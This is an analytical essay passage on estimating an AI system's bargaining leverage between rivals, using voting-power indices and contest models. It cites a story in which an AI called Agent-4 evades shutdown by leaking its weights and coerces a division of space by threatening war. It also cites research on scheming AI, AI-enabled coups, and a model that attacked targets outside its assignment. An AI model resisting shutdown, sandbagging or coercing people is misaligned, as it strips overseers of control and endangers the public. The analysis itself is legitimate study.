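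The two payments add up to 46 million, the most that either rival would pay for exclusive use. This holds at any margin and for any contest formula if both rivals value the prize equally, because the payments together cover the whole difference between "A only" and "B only". The seller can charge this much only if each rival believes that refusing would leave the other with the system.

Felsenthal and Machover point out that almost all voting theorists ignored abstention as a third choice until the 1990s, although it matters in the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can block a resolution by voting no but not by abstaining. Later indices allow for several choices. For an AI system, an analyst can follow Napel and Widgrén, work out the result of each available choice and take the largest difference between those results. If contracts or the law rule out exclusive help, only the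 last two rows of the table remain, and the system has no influence over who wins.

### Who decides where the help goes

A party chooses how to cast its votes, but several organisations may control an AI system. One company may develop the model, another may own the computers it runs on, and a government may be able to forbid a foreign rival from using it. An analyst who treats the system itself as the player credits it with power that belongs to these organisations.

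Suppose the third party's 2 votes in the assembly of 99 represent an AI system's help. The table gives the Shapley–Shubik indices for the first two cases and a variant of that index for the last.

| Who controls the 2 votes | A (49 votes) | B (48 votes) | Developer | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |
| Developer and independent host, who must agree | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
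| Developer and a host that belongs to A | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

An independent host takes half of the developer's power. If the host belongs to A, B can't use the system without A's permission, so the system is no longer a swing player, however close the contest between A and B is.

The last row uses Guillermo Owen's 1977 method for games with prior unions, which are groups of players that commit to act together before the bargaining starts. The method counts only the orders of joining in which the members of a union arrive one after another. Either A or its host completes the winning coalition in 8 of the 12 such orders here.

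The system counts as a player only if it can refuse a task, or do worse work for one side without its controllers noticing. In the second row, its cooperation would then be required along with the consent of the developer and the host, and each of the three would have an index of 1/10.

### Contests without a quota

A war or a commercial race rarely has a known quota, so a voting model can misjudge an AI system's leverage. It understates that leverage when the gap between the rivals is larger than the system's help, and overstates it when the rivals are level. A contest success function is the better tool in both cases.

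Uncertainty about the exact quota does less harm. Gelman and colleagues model elections that end in a dispute when the count is very close, as in Florida in 2000. A party's chance of winning rises from 0 to 1 across a narrow band around half the votes, instead of jumping at exactly half. One vote then has the same chance of mattering as it would with a sharp quota, as long as the band is narrow compared with the uncertainty in the forecast, as in their example of a band half a percentage point either side of 50 and a forecast error of two points. A voting model can therefore still describe a takeover bid in which a few shares are in dispute.

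### A prize that changes

An index that predicts shares of a fixed prize leaves out any stake the developer has in who wins. If B's victory would ruin the developer, its threat to help B isn't believable, and the index overstates how much the developer can get from A.

Help from an AI system can also last longer than a vote. A party that votes for one bill still has its 2 votes for the next, and the bloc it supported is no larger. An AI system may leave behind software, designs or discoveries that the rival it helped keeps. Suppose each round of help permanently adds 10 units to A, B gains nothing, and the system can always offer 10 more to either side. If the rivals start level, the system's swing value falls from 0.46 to 0.38 after one round, 0.22 after two and 0.04 after four. An index calculated at the start would overstate what the helper can charge later, so a helper whose work lasts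 should ask for most of its payment early.

The error goes the other way if the helper gains money or skills from the work, because its original weight is then too low. If the helper grows strong enough to win alone, it becomes a third contender instead of a swing player, and the two rivals may unite against it.

The helper's payoff from refusing depends on what the rivals do next. An ordinary cooperative game assigns each group a single figure for what it can obtain alone. In 1963, Robert Thrall and William Lucas proposed partition function games, in which that figure can change with how everyone else is grouped.

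Suppose a developer and A could earn 100 million together. If they don't agree and the rivals keep competing, A expects 40 million and the developer earns 20 million by selling ordinary services to both. If the rivals settle with each other instead, A gets 50 million and the developer, with only one customer left, gets 5 million. If the developer and A split the gain from agreeing equally, the developer gets 40 million in the first case and 27.5 million in the second. An analyst who always used the first figure would overstate the developer's price whenever its refusal would lead the rivals to settle.

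### Bargains that nobody can check

Felsenthal and Machover note that the idea of power as a share of a prize depends on binding agreements, so it makes no sense when voting is secret. Nobody can reward a voter for its support without knowing how it voted.

Buying help from an AI system can be like buying a secret vote. A rival sees the work it receives, but may not know whether the system could have done better or is doing better work for the other side. If the rivals are evenly matched and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the system would add nothing once hired, the swing value falls from 0.46 to 0.23, which also lowers the most that either should pay.

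The winner may also refuse to pay after the contest. In that case, the bargaining model in which temptation limits the deals people can make gives a better estimate of the price.

Measures of influence such as the Banzhaf index don't have this fault, because an unenforceable contract can lower what a helper earns without reducing its effect on who wins.

### What still applies

The swing value tests whether a player is pivotal in an uncertain contest, without needing votes or a quota. Napel and Widgrén's comparison with a shadow outcome extends the test to policy contests, where the result is a position on a scale rather than a win or a loss.

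Like a dummy party that holds nearly a quarter of the votes but has no power, an AI system can be very capable and still have no leverage if one rival will win anyway, if both rivals already have systems that do the same work, or if only one rival can use the system. A capability test can't detect this, because leverage depends on the rivals and on who controls the system.

Analysts still have to list the possible coalitions, and an AI system makes this harder. Two blocs, a developer and an independent host can form 15 different groups. In the assembly of 99, only three of these are minimal winning coalitions: the two blocs together, or either bloc with both the developer and the host. If the blocs refuse to join each other, so that every majority needs the system's 2 votes, the developer's and the host's indices each rise from 1/6 to 5/12. If the host then refuses to serve B, B becomes a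 dummy despite its 48 votes, and the developer can no longer threaten to help B.

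## Estimating the leverage of an AI system that rivals want

A rival that wants help from an AI system usually has to bargain with the company or government that controls it. If that supplier could sell to either side, its position is like that of the party with 2 votes in the assembly of 99. The system could also have aims of its own and demand something in return for its help, though this case is so far mainly theoretical. The swing value is the same in both cases because it depends on how the help affects the contest, not on who is rewarded for it. Contracts and court records provide evidence of how suppliers bargain, while writers on systems that bargain for themselves rely on models, analogies and fiction.

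### A supplier that refused a customer's terms

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and in March the government designated the company a supply chain risk, which allowed the government to bar military contractors from using Anthropic's products.

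Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In August a judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements about AI. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The vote was two to one. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

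Eight months after the designation, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. It is unclear whether a competitor took the company's place. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account of the litigation, mentions no replacement, but it does say that the government kept using ClaudeGov, the version of Claude for government customers, after the designation. The department may have been unable to replace Claude at once, or it may have been making an orderly exit, since it had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end the work.

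Anthropic was a supplier, not a swing player, because it didn't threaten to help a military rival of the United States. When two rivals are evenly matched, withholding help from one side sets it back half as much as giving that help to its rival instead.

The bargaining models treat the outside option as a fixed number, but a government can reduce what a supplier earns elsewhere. In this dispute, the designation also threatened Anthropic's sales to other firms, because contractors may have to report where they use its products in government work and stop if the department tells them to. Anthropic still didn't accept the term, and the California ruling limited how far the government could go. The department ended up without Claude and Anthropic without the department's business, which suggests that neither had enough leverage to impose its terms.

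### Systems that bargain for themselves

The most detailed account of the other case is a story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the US government orders the shutdown of a system called Agent-4 because its goals conflict with those of its developers. Agent-4 leaks its weights, the file of numbers needed to run it, and writes to leaders in several dozen countries. It offers them military and technical help so that the United States can't leave them behind. It expects little from the United States or China, because each has another system it could use instead.

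The US government responds by offering a free substitute to countries that let inspectors check their data centres. They are offered 15 percent of US AI computing power and access to the country's best model, Elara-3. Many accept, but over a dozen refuse and start using Agent-4. Demand for Agent-4's help is therefore highest where the alternatives look worst, as the swing value predicts.

At the end of the story, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, Deep-2, tell Elara-3 that they have the means to start a catastrophic war. The three systems then agree to divide outer space. Deep-2 gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The American side would probably win a war, but it accepts a quarter because it fears the losses more than the other two do. By this point Agent-4 is no longer choosing between two bidders, so its share comes from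 its capacity for destruction. The governments that hosted Agent-4 get nothing from the secret deal.

This is fiction, so it is evidence only that the steps could fit together. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, commented that the events felt a bit too fast and too optimistic, but that similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of war to humans and AI systems of roughly human ability. War destroys resources, so some division of the prize is always better for both sides than fighting. If the humans would win 70 percent of the time and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize by fighting, the humans would accept any share above 60 percent and the AI side any share above 20 percent. Both sides would therefore prefer any deal that gives the humans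 between 60 and 80 percent of the prize to war.

Goldstein thinks two obstacles to agreement are especially likely here. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI side puts its own chance at 60 percent instead of 30, it will want at least 0.5, and the two minimum demands will add up to more than the prize. AI capabilities may also grow quickly. If everyone expects the AI side's chance to reach 60 percent next year, the humans can expect at most 0.5 then, so they would do better to fight now for 0.6. He adds that the two sides may lack the shared reference points, such as borders and civilians, that help human enemies limit a war.

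Both obstacles matter to a swing player. Rivals who can't measure a system's strength can't agree on what its help is worth, and a system that grows stronger with every contract can't easily promise to remain a junior partner.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law leaves humans and advanced AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other even though both would gain from peace. As a remedy, they propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People could then trade with the systems, for example by exchanging computing power for medical research, and each side would lose future trade by attacking the other.

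Salib and Goldstein don't think a court could enforce a promise by either side not to destroy the other, since nobody would be left to sue. The same reasoning limits what a swing player can sell. A court could enforce payment for a month of research, but probably not payment for deciding a war whose winner controls the courts.

In both works, humans bargain with AI systems, so no third party can play two human groups against each other. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines the contrasting danger of AI that is loyal to a few people. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can withdraw their support. Forethought argues that advanced AI systems could replace these people, either obeying a single leader or appearing to serve everyone while secretly serving one person. A loyal system has no leverage, because it won't help anyone else. It also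 removes the leverage of any human group whose support the leader used to need, such as an army faction that could have joined either side in a coup.

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the AI Futures Project team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 percent, assuming AI systems don't take over themselves. These are personal judgements, and the tenfold range suggests the team has little evidence to go on.

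None of these writers documents a case of an AI system bargaining with rival human groups for its own ends. Such a case may still have occurred, but their claims have not been tested against anything like the cabinet records that exposed the errors in theories of coalition bargaining. It is also unclear what would count as a case, because a deal needs a party that wants something, and Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes how hard it is to discuss deals with AI systems without treating them as people. For an estimate of leverage, it may be enough that a system reliably withholds its best work unless certain conditions hold, whatever the reason.

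### What the tests measure

Capability tests offer some evidence of how much an AI system could strengthen a contestant. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. This is probably the closest such tests come to measuring help in a contest, since elections and fundraising both depend on persuasion. The study doesn't show what happens when both candidates use such a system on the same voters.

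The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. These results bear on control as well as skill, because a system that attacks the wrong target isn't fully carrying out its owner's choices.

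Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most obvious substitutes for a supplier's system. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 58, on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, about four fifths of the leader's score, although the remaining gap may be what decides a contest.

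These tests don't measure swing value, which also depends on the margin and on the best alternative available to a rival without the system. Converting an index score or a simulation success rate into units of strength requires knowing what the contest rewards. A system with twice the score could provide ten times the strength in one contest and no advantage in another.

### Working through an estimate

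An analyst can still make a rough estimate by starting with the margin and then accounting for what the system contributes, what could replace it, who controls it and who is willing to make a deal. For example, two companies might compete for a contract worth 100 million to each, in a contest that follows the difference form with $k = 0.1$.

The margin should come from a neutral source. If the margin is uncertain, the analyst should average the swing values over the possible margins. For a system worth 10 units, the average is 0.35 if margins of 0, 10 and 20 are equally likely, compared with 0.46 if the margin is certain to be 0.

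The best way to estimate how much strength the system adds is a trial in the rival's own work, in which some teams use the system and others don't. Benchmarks can overstate the gain if staff don't know how to use the system well, or understate it if they find uses that no test covers. If a trial shows that the system adds 6 units instead of 10, its swing value for evenly matched rivals drops from 0.46 to 0.29.

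The next step is to ask what the refused side would do. Let $s$ be the strength the system adds and $r$ the strength of the best substitute, which either side can get if it goes without the system. For level rivals, the swing value is

$$\frac{e^{k(s-r)} - 1}{e^{k(s-r)} + 1}$$

The system gives leverage only to the extent that it outperforms its substitute. If the system adds 10 units and the substitute adds 8, the swing value drops from 0.46 to 0.10, because the side refused the system is only 2 units behind. A substitute that is 80 percent as good therefore removes 78 percent of the leverage here, though this percentage depends on how decisive the contest is.

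| How decisive strength is | No substitute | Substitute worth 5 | Substitute worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ = 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| $k$ = 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| $k$ = 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| $k$ = 1 | above 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

In the last row, an advantage of 2 units almost decides the contest, so the supplier of a slightly better system keeps most of its leverage. The analyst should therefore estimate $k$ before dismissing a system as easy to replace. Past contests between the same rivals are the natural source of data, but there may be few of them.

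A substitute must also arrive in time. If $k$ is 0.1 and the refused side has an even chance of getting the substitute before the contest ends, the swing value is the average of 0.46 and 0.10, or 0.28. A supplier has more leverage a week before a deadline than a year before it, if its help still works at such short notice.

Whoever controls the system collects the payment. Competing bids should push the price close to 10 million, but if a developer and an independent host both have to agree, they might get only 5 million each. The developer may still have some control even if a buyer runs the system on its own machines. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court reasoned that how a company trains a model can constrain its user even if the company can't reach the model afterwards. If the weights leak, both rivals can run the system and the developer has nothing exclusive to sell.

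The last step is to check whether both rivals would accept the help. Suppose the second company refuses to use the system for security reasons and relies on the substitute worth 8. The first company then has a 55 percent chance of winning with the system and a 50 percent chance with the same substitute. The help is worth at most 5 million to it, and no competing bid raises the price. If the first company, the developer and the host share that gain equally, the developer gets about 1.7 million.

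| What the estimate includes | Total value of the help | Developer's likely share |
|---|---|---|
| Level rivals and no substitute | 46 million | 46 million |
| A substitute worth 8 | 10 million | 10 million |
| An independent host | 10 million | 5 million |
| One rival that refuses the system | 5 million | 1.7 million |

The substitute causes the largest reduction. The figures in the last column are reliable only if the partners share equally, and a developer that can wait longer than its partners might do much better.

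### The case for large leverage

A small advantage is worth a great deal in a decisive contest between evenly matched rivals. With $k$ at 1, the supplier in the example could ask for 76 million even though its customers could get a system 80 percent as good. In the cyber results, two models from the same company differed more than fourfold on one test, which suggests how such an advantage might arise. Rivals who assume an older model is an adequate substitute could be badly wrong, at least for tasks like that one.

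An AI system might also bargain better than a small party. In the impatience example, C got only 0.09 of the prize at a 10 percent loss per round, because it almost never made the offers and couldn't commit to refusing bad ones. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AI agents that can credibly commit before they bargain. For instance, one might commit to accept no less than half unless it can prove that the other would give way to a higher demand. If C could make such a commitment and the two blocs refused to join each other, its share would rise from 0.09 to 0.5.

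Commitment can also backfire. If the blocs are willing to join each other, either can win the other's support by offering a share of about 0.45, so C would get nothing if it demanded half. In DiGiovanni's model, agents can also lock in incompatible demands and end up in conflict. The model covers only two agents at a time and leaves out the choices of human developers, who could forbid such commitments or train a system not to make them.

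A system's position might improve sharply as it becomes more capable. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that the prospects of AI systems that secretly work against their developers improve drastically once the systems can automate all of AI research. A system at that stage could help one company pull ahead of another, but it might have more to gain by refusing to deal with either. This is a guess about future systems, but it is a reason not to assume that AI systems' leverage will stay at today's level.

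### The case for small leverage

However, rivals can usually get help elsewhere. The best evidence is the open-weight score and the existence of several competing suppliers, since a refused side that already has the computers can switch to the next-best system within days. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers to prevent coups, and this would also weaken any provider that tried to use a refusal as leverage. A supplier may also sell to both rivals, in which case its help no longer decides who wins.

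A system that bargains for itself is easier to replace than a political party, because its owner can retrain it or switch it off. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company would much rather have a system whose goals overlap with its own by 80 percent than by 40. They also explain that current law treats AI systems as their developers' property, so a contract with one is unenforceable at best. A system that asked for payment would give its owner a reason to replace it.

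Such a system also has reason to hurry, because it should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete, as *Making deals with early schemers* argues. It is unlikely to succeed if it tries to take over instead. An impatient party with a poor outside option has reason to settle for little. The system may get its best terms on small jobs with quick payment. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, because humans can't easily make credible promises about the distant future.

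The Anthropic dispute also supports the case for small leverage, though only for suppliers. The department was already using the company's system, and a war with Iran began within days of the quarrel. The department excluded the company rather than accept the two restrictions, which suggests that urgency does not give a supplier decisive leverage over a government. A supplier that could also have sold to Iran might have had more leverage, but no American company could legally do that.

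The rivals may also settle with each other. The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they meet far more often with each other than with it. Each uses the tribe's offer to bargain with the other, the secret gets out, and they agree on a division that leaves the tribe with nothing. The tribe stands for humans and the colonial powers for advanced AI systems. The same could happen to an AI system dealing with two governments whose diplomats meet every week. A system that can hold thousands of conversations at once would be harder to shut out than the tribe, unless the governments agreed to exclude it from their talks.
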